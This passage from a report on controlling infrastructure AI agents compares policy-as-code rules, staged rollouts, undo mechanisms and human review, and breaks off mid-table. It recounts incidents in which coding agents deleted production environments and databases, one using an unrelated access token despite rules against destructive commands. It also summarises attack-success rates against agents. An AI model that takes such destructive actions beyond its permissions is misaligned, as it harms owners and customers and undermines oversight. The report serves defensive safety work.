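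Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through the new rules. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record during an ordinary task, depending on the agent's tools. This is evidence of broader coverage, as they say, but the blocked runs were ordinary work. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before writing, and the recorded agents probably had nobody to ask. The researchers didn't measure how much useful work an agent could still do under the rules. Some of the rules also came from the earlier researchers' software, not from the written policy.

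Yu and colleagues looked more closely at translation errors. In their system, NOMOS, a model extracts candidate rules five times and a majority vote selects among them. Ordinary code also checks whether each candidate can work. These checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidates from an airline's policy and 13% of those from a retailer's. For example, the model turned a requirement to identify the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool, including those for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. A rule requiring a backup before any change could block the backup tool in the same way. In a separate trial without these checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work.

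With the checks in place, the share of data-changing actions that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. This is strong evidence that rules can control an agent that often ignores its instructions. But 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the retail ones came from a rule requiring the user's confirmation. The rules worked largely by making the agent ask a person, so they enforced human approval more than they replaced it.

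Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, went further and sought a mathematical proof. A model writes the policy as Python code, along with conditions that the code must satisfy. These take the form

{*P*} code {*Q*},

which means that if *P* is true before the code runs, *Q* is true afterwards. For the backup rule, *P* could be "no verified backup exists" and *Q* "the decision is deny". A verifier then tries to prove this for every possible input, and the model revises the code if the proof fails.

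On a benchmark of attacks against agents in ten settings, including finance and autonomous driving, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate from 52% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that judged each action directly against the policy also stopped every attack, but the agents completed 40% of their own tasks, compared with 63% under VeriGuard. However, a model writes both VeriGuard's code and the conditions it is proved against, so the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and Miculicich and colleagues say that users must check the conditions themselves. Another model extracts the facts at run time, and the proof doesn't cover its mistakes.

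| Study | Source of the rules | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondl and colleagues | A model, mostly from a written policy | Medical records | Blocked 94–100% of ordinary runs that tried to write |
| Yu and colleagues | A model, from written policies | Customer service, banking, travel and office tasks | Violations fell to 2.6% (airline) and 6.9% (retail) |
| Miculicich and colleagues | A model, from security requests | Mixed agent tasks, intensive-care records, web tasks | Attacks fell from 52% to zero in the mixed tasks |
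| Ravindran and Deochake | The researchers | 16 agent tools and 20 scenarios | All 20 scenarios correct |

None of these studies focused on rules for changing servers, databases or cloud permissions. Ravindran and Deochake's comes closest, because some of their tools run commands and modify remote services. Translation might be easier for infrastructure, where a plan lists resources and values in a fixed format, than for customer service, where many of the facts come up in conversation. But dependencies between systems are often undocumented, and translating the written rules can't add them.

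### How a deterministic rule can be wrong

A deterministic engine applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a sound one. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company would want to send them. The rule passed every structural check, but when the researchers replayed it on successful runs, it refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. An employee with the same misunderstanding would probably have noticed the mistake after two or three refusals.

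Mistakes that let actions through are harder to notice. One rule read an input called `recipient`, but the email tool's input was called `recipients`, so the rule never refused an email and produced no error. The backup rule fails in much the same way when a database has no environment tag.

Repairing such a rule can also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. When Yu and colleagues fixed a similar fault in their rules for a workplace messaging system, attacks that had succeeded in 15 of 105 runs no longer succeeded in any, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57% to 14%.

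### Testing rules before they block anything

Teams can find many of these faults with the methods they use for other software. A coverage report lists the lines of a policy that the tests have run. Suppose the backup rule has two tests. One checks that it refuses a deletion when the backup is forty days old, and the other checks that it allows a deletion when there is a fresh backup and an owner. Together they run every line. But the rule covers only one Amazon database type, and Amazon's Aurora clusters have a different type in Terraform, so the rule would not stop an agent from deleting one. To find that gap, the team would have to list every type of resource it owns and check that a rule covers deleting each one.

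A team can check its tests by deliberately putting an error in a rule and seeing whether any test fails. If someone changes the backup limit from 24 hours to 240, both tests still pass, because a forty-day-old backup exceeds either limit. The team then knows that neither test checks the 24-hour limit, and can add one with a two-day-old backup, which will fail if somebody later loosens the limit beyond two days by accident.

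Whoever writes the tests should preferably work from the original policy rather than the rule. Yu and colleagues compared their airline rules with a handwritten set, which agreed with all 228 refusals. But both sets were based on a misreading of a clause about basic-economy tickets, so they refused cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. The researchers found the error only when another model compared individual refusals with the full policy.

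A team can test a rule on real work by replaying past changes or running the rule in trial mode. If it flags none of 300 harmless changes, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of changes. This assumes that future changes resemble those in the trial. A few months of ordinary work may contain no attempt to delete an important database, so the team has to add dangerous examples.

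Trying out a rule without enforcing it gives little protection, even if the agent receives the warnings. When Miculicich and colleagues told agents that they had broken a rule and let them make a new plan, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. When the system also blocked the offending call, no attacks succeeded.

Yu and colleagues' defect rates are for customer service, and the other three studies don't measure false alarms for infrastructure rules either. It is therefore unclear how common such errors are in companies' infrastructure rules.

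### Are human reviewers any better?

Supporters of policy-as-code can reply that people lack many of the same facts. Someone at a permission prompt usually can't tell whether a database is unused, and a wrong tag misleads them as easily as it misleads a program. People are also poor at noticing a harmful sequence of actions spread across fifty prompts. And an agent can't argue its way past a rule, as it might with a person. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) therefore favours controls outside the agent.

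A corrected rule also applies to every agent from the next request onwards. By contrast, if the company loses a quarterly report, one human reviewer may remember to ask about such reports, but the other twenty may never hear of the loss.

How much this helps depends on whether mistakes repeat. Suppose a company starts with no rules and adds a perfect one after each new kind of mistake. If there are *n* kinds, each with a probability *p* of occurring in a given month, the expected number of mistakes in the month after *T* months is

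*np*(1 − *p*)*ᵀ*.

If a company corrects its rules after each incident and faces five kinds of mistake, each with a 20% chance of occurring in a given month, it expects an average of one mistake a month at first and 0.07 a month after a year. With a hundred kinds at 1% each, it also starts at one a month but still expects 0.89 after a year. Correcting rules after incidents therefore reduces common mistakes quickly and unusual ones slowly. It also can't prevent the first mistake of each kind, so teams have to anticipate those that would destroy something irreplaceable.

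The reply seems right about missing facts, wrong facts and sequences, at least when the alternative is a hurried reviewer with no special knowledge of the system. It seems weaker when the reviewer is an owner who remembers the finance report.

### Intent

When written rules don't capture what somebody wanted, the person who made the request can supply that information. Someone who asked for lower storage costs knows whether they are willing to lose the data, or can decide when asked. A policy engine often can't look up the answer because nobody has written it down, and a board member or a colleague from another team may not know it either.

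A company could let agents change only what the user has named. In Yu and colleagues' workplace messaging tests, such rules reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but they also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because those tasks involved following links and posting to channels the agent had found by reading. In banking, where users usually name the recipient or have dealt with them before, success on ordinary tasks fell by 8.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The storage agent's work is more like the messaging tasks because it has to find resources the user hasn't named. The rule would protect the finance database, but it would also prevent the agent from removing anything else it found.

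Another option is to have a model write a new policy for each request, as the system Progent does. When Yu and colleagues tested Progent on banking tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. The attacks that still succeeded all involved requests that didn't name the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month", and an infrastructure request like "cut our storage costs" is at least as vague.

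The company could also require confirmation, but that brings back the person the rules were supposed to replace, along with the approval habits described earlier. The company would also have to decide how much one "yes" covers. The unrestricted airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each "yes" covers one action, and in 36.8% if it covers everything the agent has just announced.

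The requester could instead set limits at the start, such as letting the agent resize servers but not delete anything. This takes one decision per task, and a policy engine can enforce it exactly. But the limits protect only against outcomes the requester thinks to exclude. Someone who has forgotten about the finance report may see no reason to rule out deleting a database that seems unused.

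## How staged rollout limits a bad change

The third premise is that staged rollout limits the damage from many of the mistakes that the rules miss. Figures from Meta and Microsoft support this for new versions of software, whose faults often show up quickly as errors. But several of the largest recent outages began with configuration or policy data that skipped the stages, and infrastructure agents change a lot of both.

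### From one server to all of them

A deployment pipeline first runs automated tests on a change, away from users. If the change passes, the pipeline applies it to a canary, a small part of the system that receives the change first, such as one server in a hundred. It then waits for a period called the bake time, while monitoring programs compare error rates, response times and memory use with their normal values. If the measurements stay normal, the pipeline moves on to wider waves, for example one region and then several, with another wait after each. If they don't, it stops and automatically restores the old version.

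Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, gives the best-known account of such a pipeline in *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, which AWS announced in *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020). In the typical pipeline she describes, a change waits at least an hour after it reaches the first server, at least 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later wave. The pipeline also waits for a minimum number of requests, because an hour without problems is weak evidence if nobody used the new code. According to AWS's *Amazon Builders' Library FAQs*, Amazon makes over 150 million deployments a year, or nearly five a second, so people couldn't approve them one by one.

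AWS also divides each region into Availability Zones, groups of data centres that should fail independently. According to AWS's *Implement change*, one of the company's most important deployment rules is to avoid changing several zones in a region at once.

In the storage example, a pipeline could resize one of the two servers, watch it overnight and then resize the other. But the canary would be half the system, so a small company gets less protection from staging than Amazon does.

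### What Meta's pipelines catch

The fullest public figures come from Meta. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's deployment tool and three weeks of data from more than 30,000 pipelines. The share of Meta's services that deployed without manual steps rose from 12% in early 2018 to 97% by 2023.

A common rollout plan updates 1% of a service's running copies, then 10%, then all of them. In each phase, the rollout tool updates a few copies at a time and checks that they start. After each phase, it runs more thorough health checks. A check might fail if processor use exceeds 90%, or if it is 10% higher than on copies still running the old version. By default, the tool reverts the release if a check fails.

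| | Regular services | Largest services |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments that failed | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Finished releases that developers later reverted or patched | 0.92% | 3.14% |
| Deployments that raised an alarm but that a person let through | 11.5% | 41.3% |
| Pipelines that wait for a person before the final stage | 3.5% | 28.2% |

These figures give a rough estimate of *c*, the share of remaining bad changes that staged rollout contains. The estimate assumes that every failed deployment was a bad change, and that every later revert or patch fixed a bad change the pipeline had missed. Out of 1,000 deployments of regular services, 54 fail, and about 9 of the other 946 are later reverted or patched. On these assumptions, the pipeline stops 54 of about 63 bad changes, or 86%. For the largest services, the same calculation gives 62 of 91, or 68%.

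Both estimates are probably too high. Some deployments fail because of faulty hardware, and a release that fails near the end has already reached most users. Grubic and colleagues found that failures in multi-phase deployments came either very early or very late. The late ones included small losses of performance that engineers could detect only at scale, so the researchers recommend updating one whole region midway through. But developers sometimes revert a release for reasons other than a bug, which lowers the estimates.

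If the estimates held for agents, staging alone would do much better than the people in Anthropic's experiment, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. To match the AI reviewer's 89% with staging, rules would have to stop at least 21% of bad changes when *c* is 86%, and at least 66% when *c* is 68%. But Meta's pipelines mostly deploy software and machine-learning models, and a bad release usually harms users only as it spreads, while a dangerous command can do all its damage on the first system it reaches.

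The last two rows of the table also suggest that staging does not fully replace people. At the largest services, people often decide whether an alarm matters, because no threshold keeps both false alarms and misses low. They have an advantage over someone at a permission prompt because they can see what the change has done to part of the system.

### How many requests a canary needs

A canary can't reveal a fault until enough requests have passed through it. Let *p*₀ be the normal share of requests that fail and *p*₁ the share that fail after a bad change. The canary needs about

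*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

requests. The number 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, meaning that one harmless change in twenty looks bad by chance. The number 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a truly bad change at 80%. The two square roots measure how much the failure rate varies by luck, before and after the change.

| Rise in error rate | Requests needed | Time at 10 requests a second |
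|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | A few hundred | Under a minute |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 13 minutes |
| 0.1% to 0.11% | 640,000 | 18 hours |

Small faults take far longer to find because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. A rise one tenth as large needs about 80 times as many requests to detect. A small fault can still matter, because on a service with a billion requests a day, a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11% means 100,000 more failures every day.

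The formula also assumes the team knows the normal error rate. If the team instead compares the canary with an equally small group of unchanged servers, detecting an error rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 18,500 requests in each group.

Many systems that agents operate handle far fewer than ten requests a second. An internal tool with one request a minute would take five and a half days to reach 8,000. The database in the storage example had received no connections for thirty days, so watching its error rate would reveal nothing.

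### Hundreds of overlapping changes

Suppose an agent makes 200 changes a day to one service, each followed by a 13-minute canary. If the pipeline tested the changes one at a time, it could finish only about 107 a day. If it started them at random times, each change would overlap with about four others on average, and only about one in forty would overlap with none. A rise in errors would then show that something was wrong but not which change to undo. If the wait were 12 hours instead, about a hundred changes would be under observation at any moment.

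False alarms accumulate as well. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 200 harmless changes a day would cause ten false alarms. If the pipeline watched ten independent measurements, 40% of harmless changes would trip at least one, causing 80 false alarms a day. People would probably start dismissing them, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous prompts. The team could reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per measurement, but detecting a doubling of errors would then take about 18,300 requests, or half an hour.

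Microsoft faced a version of this problem before AI agents operated infrastructure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors rollouts at Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) received several in a day. Many faults came from failing hardware or network trouble rather than rollouts.

Gandalf finds the likely culprit by comparing where and when faults occur. Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against every component updated there beforehand, and as evidence in favour of every component updated there afterwards, since a change can't cause a fault that came before it. Gandalf then gives each pairing of a fault and a component the score

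*S* = Σ *wᵢ* log[(*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1)],

where *Pᵢ* is the number of faults within a certain time after the update and *B* is the number in the 72 hours before it. Gandalf uses four time windows, starting at one hour, and gives the shorter ones larger weights *wᵢ*. In a single window, 40 faults after an update and 5 before it give log 6, a positive score. With 20 after and 18 before, the score is log(3/19), which is negative, so the update is an unlikely cause.

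Gandalf also checks the share of affected machines that had received the update. It attributes the problem to the component with the highest score, and a separate model determines whether the harm is serious enough to stop the rollout. One part of the system analyzes the hour before and after each update in about five minutes, and another analyzes 30 days of data in about three hours.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that hosts customers' machines, and that 92.4% of its alarms there were correct. No bad rollout of that software caused a high-impact outage during the period they studied. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the rollouts it flagged before they reached full production, but that percentage excludes bad rollouts it didn't flag.

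The Gandalf paper reports that Gandalf caught 99.8% of real problems in the services that manage Azure itself, but the paper's counts suggest a lower figure. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 real problems, or 95%. The 99.8% is closer to the share of the roughly 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing.

In one case, Gandalf stopped an update, but the team responsible insisted, based on experience, that the errors were unrelated, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then investigated and found that its update had caused the errors.

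Another case is more worrying for agents. A faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a customer later updated an operating system that needed it. Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update because it was the more recent change. If the storage agent deleted the finance database, the quarterly report would fail weeks later, and a system that looks for recent changes would probably attribute the failure to something changed that morning.

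Gandalf works because updates reach different machines at different times. A company could arrange this for its agents by applying each change to a random selection of servers. With two changes, some servers would have neither, some would have one or the other, and some would have both, so comparing these groups would show which change did the harm. This wouldn't help with changes to a database that every server shares, so the company would have to limit how many of those changes can be under observation at once. DORA recommends small batches, but they make a harmful change easier to find only if the agent doesn't release dozens of them together.

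### Changes that reached everything at once

Some of the worst recent outages happened at companies that already staged their software releases. CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on other companies' computers, tested each new version internally and with early adopters, and customers could then choose which of their machines received it first. But according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*, its rapid updates, which tell the software what new threats look like, skipped those stages. A program called the Content Validator checked them instead.

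On 19 July 2024, a bug in CrowdStrike's validator let a faulty update through. CrowdStrike's *Falcon content update preliminary post incident report* (2024) describes the release as a routine configuration update that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started and had to be repaired by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In a summary published that July, CrowdStrike (2024) promised to send such updates first to a canary, a small group of machines that receives a change before the rest. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) records that the company had added deployment stages and acceptance checks by August.

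The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 is the closest parallel to policy-as-code, because the program that failed checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within quota. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had rolled out new code for this program region by region, but the rollout never tested the faulty part, which ran only after a certain kind of policy change. When somebody added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere.

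A feature flag, which lets a company install code switched off and then turn it on for a few users at a time, would have helped. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports Google's statement that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. Google disabled the faulty code within about 40 minutes, but recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all needed. A rollback is also a change and can do harm if it reaches everything at once.

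Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, published reports on two outages in late 2025. On 18 November, its engineers were gradually changing the permissions on a group of databases. Every five minutes, a program queried those databases to build a file that helps detect bots. Databases with the new permissions returned duplicate entries, which doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit and crashed software across the network. Cloudflare had staged the permission change but not the release of the file that depended on it. Some queries still reached unchanged databases, so good files alternated with bad ones. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack.

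On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually rolling out protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, which for about 25 minutes affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

Speed was part of the reason for skipping the stages. CrowdStrike's update and the protection Cloudflare was installing in December were both responses to security threats, and a slow defence leaves customers exposed. But CrowdStrike's update crashed machines soon after it arrived, so a ten-minute canary on 1% of machines would probably have caught the fault with very little delay.

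These cases matter for an agent because changing permissions and switching off tools are normal infrastructure tasks. An agent's database change could pass every check and still break a program that reads from the database. To prevent this, the company has to stage both the change and whatever its programs generate from it.

The rules in a policy engine need staging too. If a new rule mistakenly refuses every change and reaches all enforcement points at once, agents can't repair anything, and the rule might even block its own correction. A company could run a new rule in trial mode, then enforce it for one team first. It also has to choose what happens when the policy engine crashes. After its outage, Google said it would redesign its program to let requests through when a check fails. That keeps customers online, but for an agent with permission to delete databases, blocking the action until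 the engine recovers would be safer.

### Operations agents that undo their own repairs

An agent can also stage a change over time by trying a repair, measuring the result and reversing the repair if things get worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that does this for failures in cloud services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing software across many machines. One agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it and a third attempts the repair. If necessary, a fourth undoes the repair by working backwards through a list of recorded actions.

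STRATUS gives each state of the system a severity score,

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights reflect how serious each is. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It records the state of the system and its severity.
2. It runs a repair of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher, the repair stays. Otherwise, STRATUS undoes the whole repair.
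4. If the failure persists, it tries another repair, up to nine more times.

Chen and colleagues prove that no repair attempt can leave the system with a higher severity than it had when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. It covers the states before and after each attempt, but not those in between. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30, and customers would experience that higher severity until the undo brings it back to 15.

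The results suggest that undoing failed repairs helps a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested three versions of the system, all using GPT-4o, on 13 simulated failures:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |

Without the undo, each attempt started from the damage left by the last one. The 95% confidence interval for the full system is wide, from about 42% to 87%, because there were only 13 cases. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but eight of them had a flaw that let agents clear the fault by restarting programs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not work on real failures.

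STRATUS also depends on its severity score. Deleting the finance database would cause no alert and make no machine unhealthy, so the score would stay the same and the deletion would count as acceptable. STRATUS guards against this separately by refusing destructive actions it can't reverse or replacing them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Newer models do better, but the advantage of the undo mechanism has become less clear. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems, 34 of them from the two benchmarks that Chen and colleagues had used. Several of its researchers had also worked on STRATUS. STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, slightly more than Claude Code with the same model (75.6%), and Clark and colleagues credit the undo mechanism for the lead. When they added noise, meaning the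 brief, harmless disturbances that production systems always have, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. Noise misled the agents about the cause of a failure. It might also have led STRATUS to misjudge whether its repairs had worked, though the experiment didn't test this.

Without noise, STRATUS still repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed, partly by making more attempts. This is encouraging if failed attempts are harmless, but the benchmark counted successful repairs and did not measure any damage the attempts caused.

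Clark and colleagues also cite a March 2026 news report that Amazon had tightened its controls on code changes after several production outages, one of them caused by AI. Amazon evidently still needed those controls despite its years of experience with staged rollout.

Undoing an action also requires knowing whether it happened. Suppose an agent asks a cloud provider to create a server, the provider creates it, and the network fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error. If it tries again, the company gets two servers. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 12 tasks, each run with and without the fault. Agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Where an agent had succeeded without the fault, it recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply retried caused a duplicate action in 53.3% of trials.

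A record kept by the agent hardly helped, because it couldn't show whether the provider had carried out the request. Idempotency keys worked much better. The agent attaches the same key to a request and its retry, and the service ignores the retry if it has already completed the original request. On the three tasks where the service supported these keys, the agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. On five other tasks without protection against duplicates, every retry test produced a duplicate action.

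Sah and colleagues ran their main experiment on two small models, but larger commercial models showed a similar gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. A company that wants its agents to undo their work should therefore first check which of its services can recognise a repeated request.

It is still unclear how well these designs work outside tests. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research survey, recommends reversible actions for agents, among other practices, but the evidence for those practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

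### Four conditions for staging

Staged rollout can contain a bad change only if four conditions hold. The company must be able to divide the system so that the change reaches one part first. The harm must show up in something the company measures, and it must do so before the rollout reaches the whole system. The company must also be able to restore the old state.

Common infrastructure changes meet these conditions to very different degrees:

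| Change | Can reach one part first | Harm shows in a measurement | Harm shows soon | Old state can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a web service | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes, unless it altered stored data |
| Fewer servers for a busy service | Yes | Yes | At the next traffic peak | Yes |
| Network rule that blocks too much | By region or team | Yes | Within minutes | Yes |
| Network rule that exposes private data | By region or team | Rarely | Perhaps never | The rule can, the leaked data can't |
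| Deletion of the finance database | No | When the report fails | After up to three months | Only from a backup |

The two network rules show why it isn't enough to sort changes by type. An agent might edit the same line of the same file in both cases. A canary would catch the rule that blocks too much, because users would see errors. The rule that exposes data would cause no errors, so the rollout would continue. Staging is therefore better at protecting a service's availability than its security.

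Staging contains a bad change only if the change meets all four conditions, so *c* can't exceed the share of bad changes that meet the hardest one. If no measurement detected the harm from half of an agent's bad changes in time, staging could contain at most the other half, however carefully the company planned its waves. The 86% figure comes from Meta, which has spent years building measurements for its services. Most companies would start with fewer measurements.

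A policy engine could check two of the conditions before a change begins. One rule could require at least ten similar resources in the plan before allowing a canary, and another could refuse any action that has no tested way to reverse it. The other two conditions depend on the service, so somebody who knows it has to decide which measurements would reveal harm and how long to watch them, but they could decide this once per service instead of once per change.

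## Changes that cannot be undone

Staged rollout limits harm only when a company can restore the old state, and some changes destroy the old state immediately. In three incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted live systems or data. Fairly simple rules could probably have blocked all three deletions, but none was in force where the agents were working. In the two cases where data was deleted, the owners recovered most or all of it, largely from copies the agent's command hadn't reached.

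### Degrees of irreversibility

An engineer can undo some changes at once, for example by returning a server to its old size. Other changes take time or money to undo, or can't be undone without losing data. If a company restores a deleted database from last night's backup, customers wait during the restoration and up to a day's records are missing. Some changes are permanent, such as deleting data that has no backup. Disclosing a secret is also permanent. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't retrieve files that a stranger has already used the password to copy.

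The same command can belong to any of these groups. Deleting a database is easy to undo if the provider keeps it for two days, harder if only a backup survives, and impossible if no copy exists. A rule therefore can't determine from the command alone whether an action is reversible.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be fairly rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model classified each call separately, often without information about whether a backup existed. The sample covered every kind of work, and deletions may be more common in infrastructure operations.

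### What staging can still do

If a canary deployment deletes one database out of a hundred, stopping the rollout saves the other 99 but cannot bring back the first. When there is only one database, a canary cannot limit the damage, because the first stage carries out the whole change.

Staging can still limit how much a mistake destroys, as an accident that didn't involve AI shows. Atlassian (2022) describes how the software company deleted customers' sites while trying to remove an old app from them. The team requesting the removal had supplied site identifiers instead of app identifiers, and the deletion program accepted both. A colleague who reviewed the script checked which function it called but not the identifiers. A test run couldn't reveal the error because those identifiers didn't exist in the test environment.

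Atlassian's first production run covered only 30 sites and worked because its identifiers came from an earlier, correct list. The second run used the wrong list and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes.

A customer complained after eight minutes. If the script worked at an even pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. If the second run had paused for an hour after its first ten sites, a complaint might have come in time to save most of the rest. An agent that deletes resources in bulk should start with a small batch whenever its list changes, even if the script has already worked.

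### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

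Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", in a published rebuttal. It called the interruption brief and extremely limited, and said no customers had contacted it about the problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. But TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment.

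The two accounts are compatible, because the agent could have decided to delete the environment and excessive permissions could have allowed it to. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but might have chosen a smaller repair.

According to the Financial Times, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Kiro also requests authorisation by default, but it is unclear from both accounts whether somebody had turned that off or approved the deletion. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

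The damage was hard to undo but apparently not permanent, since neither account mentions lost data. AWS keeps its regions separate, which probably confined the failure to one of them.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single delete command. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups were lost because they were on the same volume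 as the database.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms the token and the command. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used an older API endpoint that deleted the volume immediately.

The two sides disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane says he created it to add and remove domain names, that nothing warned him it could do more, and that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. These limits control where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database.

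Reports also conflict on whether the data survived. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. This was on Sunday, two days after the deletion.

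*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) says that the recovery relied partly on the three-month-old backup and that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data. Crane and Railway contradict this, and their statements are more credible because the two agreed after an open dispute.

No person approved the deletion. Crane's project rules and Cursor's instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but no program enforced this. When Crane asked why it had deleted the data, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

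### The July 2026 database reset

The third incident happened on 28 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in detail in a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

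The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. Prisma, the tool behind it, made such comparisons by emptying a disposable "shadow database" and rebuilding it from a record of past changes. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied all 22 production tables. Two of them were not rebuilt because the record was out of date and didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

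Madden (2026), who writes for Prisma, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma's tool wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The tool usually created this database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so their customers had to enter an address by hand. Prisma's documentation warned them not to use the main database's address.

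The agent did not need human approval, because the developer had given it permission to work alone. A permission prompt might not have helped much, because the command's name sounds like a harmless comparison and the only sign of danger was the address that followed it.

### Rules that would have refused the deletions

| Incident | Rule that would have refused the action | Enforcement point | Would a canary have helped? |
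|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Agents may not delete a production environment | AWS's own platform | Perhaps, if the environment had separable parts |
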